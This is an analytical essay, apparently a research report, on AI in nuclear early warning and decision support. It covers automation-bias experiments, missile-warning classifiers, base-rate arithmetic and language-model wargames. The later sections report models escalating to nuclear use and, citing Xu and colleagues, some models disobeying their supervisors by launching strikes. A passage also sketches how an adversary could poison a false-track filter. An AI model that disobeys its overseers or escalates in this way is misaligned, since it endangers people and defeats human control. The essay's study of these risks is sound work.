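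In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Burga compares this to Petrov's situation in 1983, because the software indicated an attack and the evidence people could read for themselves did not. But Petrov had to judge whether missiles were already in flight, while Burga's participants had to predict whether an enemy was about to launch. Their task was strategic warning, which is closer to RYAN, with software adding up the indicators.

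### How many people struck

| Group | AI's record in the first four crises | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| Reliable AI | Right every time | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| Flawed AI | Wrong once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The percentages are Burga's, and the counts are reconstructed from them. These counts are the only whole numbers that fit the percentages and add up to 113, and they reproduce the p-value of 0.967 that Burga reports for the difference between the first and last groups.

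When the reliable AI wrongly advised a strike, 31.4 per cent of people struck, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI. The advice accounts for the difference of 22.6 percentage points, which means it led about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have held back (22.6 out of 91.2) to strike.

Most of those who struck probably believed the AI's warning, rather than obeying it despite disbelief. The reliable AI's assessment also raised participants' own estimates of the danger, and across the experiment those estimates predicted nearly nine in ten launch decisions. People tended to strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above roughly 61 per cent. Someone who read the calm indicators as a 20 per cent risk and averaged that with the AI's 67 per cent would have had to give the AI's figure about 87 per cent of the weight to reach that threshold (0.13 × 20 + 0.87 × 67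 ≈ 61). On this rough model, the people who struck had almost replaced their own reading with the AI's.

Critics of the human-control pledges worry about cases like this. Every participant was free to refuse, and a person made every decision to strike, so the experiment would have satisfied a pledge that covers only the decision. But the wrong number had already misled participants when they were judging how much danger they were in.

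People were about 3.5 times as likely to follow wrong advice from the reliable AI as from the flawed one, which fits the reliability paradox. If that ratio held in a warning centre, a crew using the reliable software would act on fewer false alarms only if it raised less than about 29 per cent as many as the flawed software.

Burga also ran the experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After the reliable AI's advice, GPT-3.5 struck in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent, and neither struck without it. However, each condition had only ten runs, and both models have long been superseded by those in studies such as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

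### Why one failure made such a difference

The drop from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent after a single mistake is larger than it should have been if people were judging the AI only by its record. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the trials. Four successes out of four then suggest a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent, that the AI will be right next time. Three out of four suggest 4/6, or 67 per cent. Advice that is right two times out of three is still worth considering, yet the group with the flawed AI struck about as often as people who had no adviser.

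The kind of mistake the AI made probably mattered more than the number of mistakes. The flawed AI had raised a loud alarm in a crisis whose indicators looked calm, and the fifth crisis repeated that pattern. Participants who had used that AI had seen such an alarm prove false within minutes of facing another. The other group had only seen the AI do well, so they had to weigh their own hurried reading of the crisis against its perfect record.

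If so, participants may have learned to recognize one particular fault, and practice with a false alarm might do little for a crew whose software later misses a launch or makes a subtler mistake. The experiment also cannot distinguish good judgment from algorithm aversion. Rejecting the AI's advice was correct in the fifth crisis, so people who had stopped considering it altogether would have scored as well as those who had checked it carefully. Separating the two would take another crisis in which the AI's alarm was true and the indicators were ambiguous.

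### How much weight the result can bear

The main comparison is between 11 people who struck in one group and 3 in another. A standard test on those counts suggests that, if the advice had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty (0.02). That meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but not the stricter 0.0166 that Burga applied when comparing people with language models. If two of the eleven had not struck, the result would have missed the usual threshold too. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the advice runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

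The reassuring result for the flawed AI is also imprecise. With 4 strikes among 44 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per cent. The lack of a significant difference from the group without AI therefore does not rule out some remaining effect.

Burga's participants had an average age of 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. About 7 per cent, or eight people spread over three groups, knew something substantial about nuclear security. That is too few to show whether such knowledge protects people against a false warning. All participants faced the same test crisis, so a quirk in its wording could have affected the result. No journal had reviewed the thesis when Burga posted the summary.

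The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a person. Burga acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible human analyst just as readily, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for what happened. This is a serious possibility, because the aircraft experiments found that people treated human and AI advice much alike, and Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports surveys in which the way strike options were presented strongly influenced the choice. The missing comparison matters a good deal for judging whether replacing an analyst with software would make things worse, but it matters less for judging the pledges, because a wrong assessment misleads a leader whether a person or software wrote it.

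### Whether officers and leaders would defer more or less

Burga gives reasons why real decision-makers might be either less or more likely than the participants to follow a false AI warning. People may rely on a machine to save effort, and they would presumably put more effort into a real nuclear decision than into a survey. Senior decision-makers may also be more sceptical of AI than the participants were, and more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and complexity make it harder to think, and a real system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could read through. Its operators might also have had years of good experience with it, while the participants had experience from only four crises.

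Evidence from other fields tends to support the worry about experience. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on safety reviews, Stein (2026) finds that experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear work do less of their own checking even when a system is highly accurate, and become less likely to notice when it fails. The Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, suggests that an officer in Petrov's place today might be much less willing to question the computer, because people are getting used to relying on such systems.

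It still seems very unlikely that 31 per cent of presidents would start a nuclear war on a forecast of 67 per cent. Striking has no consequences in a survey, and 3 of the 34 people without any AI did it while the indicators looked calm. It would be more useful to know what officers would do short of a launch. Participants could only strike or not strike, whereas a real command can put forces on alert, a less drastic step that commanders took in 1979 and 1980 on warnings they doubted. Burga describes a scenario in which the other country sees an alert that nothing seems to have provoked and raises its own, and the first country's analysts then take that response as proof that the software was right. RYAN's officers contributed to a similar cycle. An experiment that offered an alert as a third choice might find that participants accepted that step much more often than a strike.

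### Later exercises with human players

Nobody appears to have repeated Burga's experiment with officers or nuclear specialists. In April 2026, Kahn and colleagues still described the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper on AI advice in nuclear decisions presented at a British conference in June 2026, relied on theory and on reports of AI targeting in Gaza and Ukraine.

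Several wargames have addressed related questions without answering this one. In an exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), players expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines, and the researchers were struck by how much players discounted the output of AI tools. There are two possible explanations for the apparent conflict with Burga's result. People who have just watched an AI succeed four times have a reason to trust it that players using one for the first time may lack. Stated confidence can also differ from behavior, as it did among the radiologists who rated AI advice as worse but still relied on it.

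The think tank CSIS ran a randomised trial in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on their strategy. It did not test whether they would believe a warning from their own system.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups played through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added warnings about points where bias might arise. Players trusted AI output when it agreed with them and tended to disregard it when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. The report gives no acceptance rates. Any improvement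 in the third round could have come from practice, since the groups had already played the crisis twice. Many of the observations are players' opinions about how real leaders would behave.

If trust is selective in this way, Burga's test crisis may have been an easy one, because its alarm contradicted the indicators, and that is when confident people should be most inclined to dismiss an alarm. Pogrebna and Paul add that people who are unsure of themselves may rely on the system too much, which could describe novices with four seconds per indicator. Experienced officers might do better in a quiet month but worse in a year like 1983, when many of them already expected an attack and a false alarm would have seemed to confirm it.

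In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for wargames simple enough to run dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice. He thinks they would predict real behaviour better than surveys do, because players live with the consequences of their choices over several turns. His case is reasonable, though he has a connection to this work, as Burga thanks him for advice on the thesis.

### Whether the training would work for a warning crew

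Burga suggests showing operators different kinds of software failure in simulations, but calls the evidence for this tentative. The remedy worked in the experiment partly because participants learned the truth right after each crisis. Warning crews get such feedback on space launches and missile tests, but almost none on attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists a "dearth of training data" as one reason not to trust AI with nuclear decisions, and the people who would supervise the AI have the same shortage.

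Their trust must therefore come from routine detections and from exercises. Years of correctly identifying test launches would give the software a record like the reliable AI's, but on an easier task than recognizing an attack. In exercises, the designers decide how often the software is wrong. If every simulated alarm represents a real attack, because the exercise is meant to rehearse the response, the crew is in the same position as the group that struck most often. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained in a similar way, with little practice at recognizing false alarms.

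It is hard to say how many of the simulated alarms in training should be false. One in four would be far too few for realism, since a peacetime attack warning is almost certain to be false. But a crew that had dismissed 99 simulated alarms out of 100 might also dismiss a real attack. No single proportion of false alarms would train crews to trust warnings the right amount in both a quiet week and a crisis, so practising ways of checking an alarm may be more useful than adjusting how much crews believe it.

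Checking an AI's warning also requires other evidence. Burga's participants could fall back on the indicators once they had lost faith in the AI, because all 25 were on the page. A crew that saw only a fused score could learn from an exercise that the score was fallible and still have no better evidence. Designers can also simulate only the failures they have thought of, and probably no one before 1980 would have scripted a chip that replaced zeros with twos.

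That chip failed again three days later, while the first failure was fresh in the officers' minds, which made the second alarm something like a field trial of Burga's remedy. The Pentagon responded more mildly the second time, but SAC's crews started their engines again because policy required it, regardless of what the officers thought of the computer.

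## Machine learning in missile warning and the problem of explaining an alert

The AI in Burga's experiment was fictional, but the American military is putting machine learning into missile warning. Engineers wrote the rules for older warning software by hand, such as a rule that an object below a certain speed is not a missile. A machine-learning program works out its own rules from thousands of past examples. It may be more accurate, but when it gives a wrong alert, nobody can look up the rule that produced it.

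### What the military is buying

The best-documented project deals with false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has linked as one moving object, and most possible missile tracks turn out to be something else. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports for the Space Force that its personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies only five or six real events a month, which seems low for a period that included the war in Ukraine. The two figures may therefore not measure the same things. Even with a tenth as many false alarms per real event, more than 99 per cent of the tracks would still be false.

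Anita McCorvey, a civilian official who leads support for the warning satellites, won $3 million in a Space Force competition to build software that removes false tracks. The software assesses dozens of features of each track in real time, including motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. In daily operations, that would reduce the tracks a crew handles from about nine an hour to fewer than two.

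Sodders does not say how many real events the trial contained, so it is hard to judge the claim that the software discarded nothing real. If real events were as rare in the trial as in daily operations, there were about 83. A program that wrongly discards one real launch in 28 would still have about a one in twenty chance of discarding none of the 83. The developers may well have included more real launches, but the result would be more convincing if the number were reported.

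It is also unclear how much of the sorting a crew can see. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that when the system had low confidence in a track, it would still "present it to the operator". Both descriptions could be right if the software hides the obvious false tracks and passes on the borderline ones. Either way, operators can overrule it only on tracks that reach the screen. McCorvey wanted to leave operators so little to read and evaluate that "all they have to do is make the final decision", which is close to the arrangement that critics of the human-control pledges describe as a danger.

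Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop's software would enter service in 2025 at the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites. No public announcement seems to confirm that it did.

A broader change came on 23 September 2025, when the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing satellite data, under a programme called FORGE. SciTec (2025), the company that wrote it, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning AI and machine learning at every stage of the processing, and says this lets crews detect stealthier threats sooner. Neither Space Operations Command, which runs the squadron, nor Space Systems Command, which managed the purchase, mentions AI in its announcement. SciTec had reason to stress AI because it was promoting its product and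 had announced the planned sale of the company ten days earlier. The commands may have considered AI a technical detail. These accounts do not show whether machine learning decides what the crew sees or only cleans up the images.

FORGE also makes the false-track problem harder. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and the same presumably applies to more sensitive processing. Some of the gain from a better filter would then only offset the extra false tracks.

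The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has asked companies for AI software that fuses live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Responses to the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, are due by 24 September 2026. New data must appear on the display within five seconds of arriving, preferably two. The software must also generate alerts with confidence scores, for use with a human in the loop, with a human on the loop or in "automated workflows". The same alert could therefore go to an officer who weighs it or straight into another program.

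The unit also requires "transparent reasoning" and data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. Companies must document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. These demands are more specific than anything in the human-control pledges. But the request sets numerical targets for speed and data volume and none for accuracy, and it does not define transparent reasoning. It lists proof that a company can test its models on realistic cases as a "differentiator", which helps a bid but is not required.

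Judging by the volume targets, a crew could check little of the underlying data. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. A burst would probably come during an attack or a serious false alarm, when checking matters most.

### Warning software that nobody calls nuclear

Experts seem to disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear warning. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop for 30 officials, academics and other specialists. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they broadly agreed that AI is already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also writes that AI-enabled systems already monitor airspace and track threats. But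 in June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about the benefits and dangers of nuclear AI, told War on the Rocks that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said work continued on uses such as cybersecurity for NC3, but that the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

The accounts differ partly because people mean different things by AI. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow written rules, to combine data from several command centres, and that it is "likely exploring" machine learning. If rule-based programs count as AI, then AI has been in nuclear warning for decades. Participants put early warning among the low-stakes uses, which is surprising because an early-warning system would tell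 a president about an attack. They seem to have had the rule-based programs in mind.

People also disagree about which systems count as nuclear. Space Operations Command says the unit that includes the 11th Space Warning Squadron provides both strategic and theatre warning, meaning it watches for attacks on the United States and for shorter-range missiles in regional wars. The Defense Innovation Unit's request does not mention nuclear weapons, and Military Times presents it as help for missile-defence operators, who must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The Pentagon can therefore give nuclear AI a low priority and still end up with machine learning in the first minutes of nuclear warning, through software it bought for another purpose. A rule that applied only to "nuclear" systems might miss that software.

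Any such rule would be new, since the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. They also thought much of the system was still too old to run AI, which gives the government some time to write guidance.

### How a classifier turns heat into a score

An infrared satellite detects a bright spot in one image and another, slightly further along, in the next. Software links the spots into a track and calculates features such as speed and climb. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, then turns the features into a single number. The simplest kind adds up weighted evidence:

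z = −6 + 4a + 3b + 2c

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this invented example, *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well the track's speed, climb and brightness match a missile's, from zero (no match) to one (perfect match). The second line converts the total, *z*, into a score between zero and one. If all three features match perfectly, *z* is 3 and the score is 95 per cent. If the climb does not match at all but the other two match perfectly, *z* is 0 and the score falls to 50 per cent.

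Developers start with arbitrary weights, run the program on past tracks whose cause they know, and adjust the weights slightly each time to bring the scores closer to the right answers. An operator could still read the finished formula and see, for instance, that speed counts for more than climb.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, repeats this step many times. It calculates hundreds of weighted sums from the features, then hundreds more from the results, and large networks have millions of weights or more. The intermediate numbers usually do not correspond to speed, climb or any other named quantity. Developers can print out every one of them, but a person could not follow the calculation from the printout, and any shorter account leaves part of it out.

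Public descriptions of the false-track software do not specify what kind of model it uses, so it may be closer to the simple formula. The Defense Innovation Unit's software is unlikely to be, because the unit wants it to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone." The unit also wants the software to make its reasoning transparent. These aims conflict, because analysts may be unable to check a pattern in a few minutes if they could not have found it themselves.

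### What an explanation can tell an operator

Many explanation tools estimate how much each feature contributed to a score, often by changing or removing features and recalculating. This works well for the simple formula, but features in a neural network interact. Suppose a model gives a track a score of 95 per cent if it has both the speed and the climb of a missile, and 5 per cent otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the score by 90 points, so each seems to account for the whole rise. Shapley values, a common method, give each feature 45 points. That is a reasonable convention, but an operator who saw "speed: 45 points" would not learn that speed alone does not raise the score.

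Another approach is to show similar past cases. Agahi describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A trained operator could quickly judge the comparison by viewing the new plume beside the most similar old ones, if the records contain a similar case.

Both tools can show which parts of the data raised the score, but not whether the data are true. On 9 November 1979, when a simulated raid appeared on NORAD's live screens, such an explanation would have been accurate but misleading, attributing the high score to many objects with the speeds and paths of Soviet missiles. A record of the data's origin might have been much more useful, because it could have shown that no satellite or radar had reported those objects. Provenance may therefore be the more valuable of the Defense Innovation Unit's two requirements. But it would help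 only if the software labelled the data correctly on entry, and investigators in 1979 never established how the simulation had reached the display.

American warning teams have about three minutes to rate a warning, and reading an explanation that lists three dozen features, at five seconds each, would take all of that time. The officers would also need to understand the explanation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. An explanation that satisfies the developers may therefore mean little to a duty officer.

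Research on other kinds of work gives little reason to expect that explanations would stop crews from accepting wrong alerts. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make people accept a system more readily, but often do not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verification made people less complacent, and Romeo and Conti cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to check. So a crew would probably benefit more from a quick way to open the raw infrared images than from a list of reasons for the alert.

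Leaving out the reasons for an alert is also risky. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

### Unfamiliar and deceptive signals

A program that sorts tracks into missiles and false alarms will normally give a score to anything, including an object unlike all its training examples. The crew cannot tell from the score alone when it is unreliable. Stengel acknowledged part of this problem when he said developers must add each country's new or modified weapons to the training data. They can do so only after someone has observed the weapon, so the software is least prepared for a missile an enemy has kept hidden.

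The sensors are changing too. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning network. Space Operations Command says FORGE will also process data from satellites in low and medium orbits, far closer to the Earth than the SBIRS satellites whose false tracks Northrop's software was meant to remove. The same launch seen from those orbits would have a different brightness, background and apparent speed. Developers will need new examples, and the first crews to use the new satellites will not know how far to trust the old software's scores.

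Developers can add a check that flags inputs unlike the training data. It would help flag a faulty sensor or a new type of rocket, but a real all-out attack would also be unlike anything in the data. A crew that saw "unfamiliar" beside hundreds of tracks could not tell whether it meant a fault or a real attack.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists technical risks that include gaps in training data, unpredictable interactions between connected AI systems, and deliberate action by an adversary. Lin (2025) argues that some of the risks of AI in the nuclear enterprise are inherent in machine learning, which would mean that better engineering can reduce them but not remove them.

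An adversary could interfere by spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) or by poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a program learns). Participants in the workshop thought the risk of poisoning was still high. A country planning a first strike would want the software to discard its missiles, and it might manage this without breaking into a computer, because the algorithms in the false-track software draw on operational logs. Over several years, it could stage harmless events with some unusual feature, wait for American crews to record them as false, and then give its missiles the same feature. This would be slow and unreliable, and nobody has publicly reported an attempt, but a program with fixed rules would not be vulnerable to it.

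A third country or a terrorist group might see an advantage in faking an attack, but a nuclear rival has less reason to, because it would suffer the retaliation. An explanation tool would not expose a good fake, since the fake would have the features the software uses to identify missiles.

### How a score of 99.99 per cent can mean 9 per cent

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten alerts with a score of 90 per cent turn out to be real. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers compare their scores with known outcomes and adjust the scores to match. They can do this for missile launches, because satellites observe tests and regional wars, but not for nuclear attacks on North America, because none has happened.

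A score can also mislead even when the program's error rates are exactly right, because it depends on how common the developers assume the event to be. When an event is rare, developers often train the program on roughly equal numbers of real and false examples so that it has enough of both to learn from. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the program will calculate scores as if the event happened about half the time.

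Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A warning program detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If its developers assumed attack and no attack were equally likely, an alert would score 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.0001), or 99.99 per cent.

But in ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the program would detect practically all of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the remaining days. Only 100 of those 1,100 alerts would be real, or about 9 per cent. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

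chance of attack after an alert = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

A 9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still an emergency, and about 9,000 times the chance on an ordinary day. It is a good reason to wake a general and check every other sensor, but a terrible basis for a launch. An officer who saw only "99.99 per cent" could not tell whether the alert justified more checks or a launch.

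A second sensor with the same error rates would make alerts much more reliable if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alert from both would be real about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the second sensor gives a false alarm on half the days when the first one does, both will give one on the same day once in 20,000 days, and an alert from both will be real only about 17 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly the value of the second sensor falls as the two share more errors.

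| How often the second sensor is fooled when the first is | Chance that an alert from both is real |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99.9% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| 1 time in 2 | 17% |
| Every time | 9% |

A program that assumed independent errors would give the same score in all five cases. With one false alarm every 27 years, it would take centuries to learn from experience which row described the real system. Engineers would have to work it out from the design by tracing everything the two sensors have in common.

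When a single program reads both satellite and radar data, one flaw in it can cause errors in both readings. Using a separate classifier for each sensor would help, though less if the same company trained both on the same simulated attacks.

The likelihood that an alert is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of attack on a day of severe crisis were 1 in 100, an alert from the first sensor alone would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. Someone would have to estimate that chance, and could be as wrong as the KGB was about American intentions under RYAN. A leader who believed the chance was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 100,000 would be almost certain of an attack when the alert was probably false.

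The inputs to this example are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a nuclear attack. This is a reason for displays to show sensor evidence separately from any prior judgment of how likely an attack was. A crew could then see how much of an alarming number came from a satellite and how much from someone's assumption.

### What better software could improve

The same arithmetic supports the case for AI. If better software cut the false alarms in the example by 80 per cent without missing more attacks, a false alarm would occur about once in 137 years, and the chance that an alert was real would rise from 9 to 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure from the Space Force's trial applied to individual tracks, most of which never become attack warnings, so the real improvement could be much smaller. But a crew with fewer false tracks to dismiss would have more time for each doubtful one.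 One objection, based on Hawley's work on Patriot, is that the crew would also get less practice at dismissing false ones.

Agahi suggests that AI could also monitor the warning system itself, by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. This seems one of the safest uses, because a wrong result would usually lead an engineer to inspect a working sensor. However, a crew might dismiss a real warning because the software had flagged the sensor as faulty. NORAD's simple fixes after the chip failure of June 1980 showed that this job does not always require machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any proposed use of AI with simpler remedies like these.

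Supporters also hope that AI will give leaders more time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), an article by Scharre and Depp republished by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that proper use of AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection. But even instant assessment would save the warning teams only about three minutes, and radars still could not detect the missiles until they came into view. AI would save more time by resolving false alarms sooner. In 1979, software might have done this by comparing the displayed raid with live sensor data.

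Some specialists at the workshop feared that AI would have the opposite effect, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up a conflict. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, share that fear and add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The effect would depend largely on how commanders used the time saved. An officer who received an assessment two minutes sooner could spend that time comparing it with the raw sensor data, or could call the president two minutes earlier with a less thoroughly checked warning.

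Workshop participants also noted that governments can create decision time in other ways, some possibly less risky than AI. Relying on submarines to retaliate later, the option Chambers and colleagues describe, could give an American president hours to decide, while a faster classifier could save a few minutes.

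## AI that proposes military options

Once the warning teams have rated an alert, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on a list of options that planners wrote long before. The person or program that drafts the list has the last chance to shape the president's order.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond quickly to complex situations. He expected AI to lead to faster, better-informed decisions, but said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He did not specify whether the tools would draft options, rank them or only organise the information behind them.

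Cotton, the officer whose job was to brief the president, also asked for research into the risks of "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Critics of the human-control pledges worry about much the same thing.

Cotton also warned that without common, trusted data, leaders might face "contradictory or disjointed" information, which any commander would want to avoid. But contradictions between sources exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and a program that removed those contradictions before presenting options would also remove that safeguard.

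Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, wants to use "data advantage, for decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In military language, decision advantage means deciding better and sooner than the enemy. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned in August 2026 that AI might let adversaries speed up their targeting, which would shorten decision times and make escalation more likely. A Russian or Chinese commander could presumably raise the same concern about American plans.

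Nuclear commanders may also receive advice software from elsewhere in the military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking command systems across all the armed forces. AI would analyse incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to include NC3 in the linked systems.

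Outside the United States, public statements about decision-support tools for nuclear commanders seem to be rare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The seven include Russia, which has joined none of the joint pledges, so the count presumably covers looser statements too.

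### How a menu steers a choice

A list of options can steer a leader who is free to choose any of them. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, observes that AI systems on Pentagon networks increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. Another INSS article describes how a military can use AI to filter information, order options and speed up commitment, leaving less room for political intervention.

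An AI that proposes military options most obviously influences a decision through which options it presents. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed President John F. Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, as The New Republic recounts, and he chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy instead. He could do that because his advisers, whose recorded meetings ran to 43 hours, had time to develop alternatives.

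The name of an option matters too. The first Trump administration's missile defence review counted attacks on an enemy's launchers as missile defence, according to The New Republic. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability. A leader who would hesitate over an option called "first strike" might accept the same attack if it were labelled "missile defence".

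The order of the options can also affect which one is chosen by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time they asked language models a question about nuclear policy. On arms-control questions with two possible answers, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever answer came second 65 per cent of the time. The effect was much smaller on questions about escalation.

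The predicted consequences are the least visible influence, because even unbiased predictions can mislead. Suppose the STRATCOM commander gives the president predicted deaths for five options. Each option would actually kill a million people, but the software's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 200,000. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 770,000, or 1.16 standard deviations too low, so a president who picks that option will usually expect too few deaths. More options make the underestimate larger. With twenty, the lowest estimate would average about 630,000.

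Statisticians can correct for this by pulling extreme estimates back towards the average, but they need to know how large the errors usually are. Nobody has ever been able to compare the deaths predicted in a nuclear war plan with a real result.

A president can reject an option on the page but may never notice that one is missing. Jensen and colleagues found such gaps in the lists of answers they gave to AI models, although two specialists had written the lists and others had reviewed them. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of the rest. On arms control, models rejected both listed answers 14 times out of 24 and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the list had not offered.

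It is harder to measure how well people check the military options AI proposes than how well they check attack warnings. A warning is either true or false, so researchers can count how many false ones people accept. Experts disagree about which response to a crisis is best, so there is no agreed standard for counting how often people accept a bad list of options.

### Language models in simulated crises

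The best-known studies of language models in simulated crises date from 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced. Rivera and colleagues had five models act for invented countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first and none had calmed the crisis by the end. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and that nuclear escalation was rare. They also cite a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models disobeyed their supervisors by launching nuclear strikes.

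Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The human players make this a better test than most, but Jensen and colleagues note that the game included no nuclear options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer contest with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

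At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne had added a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme step short of all-out war, and both times the rule changed it to all-out war. At least one such accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, so some of the escalation came from the rule.

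Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

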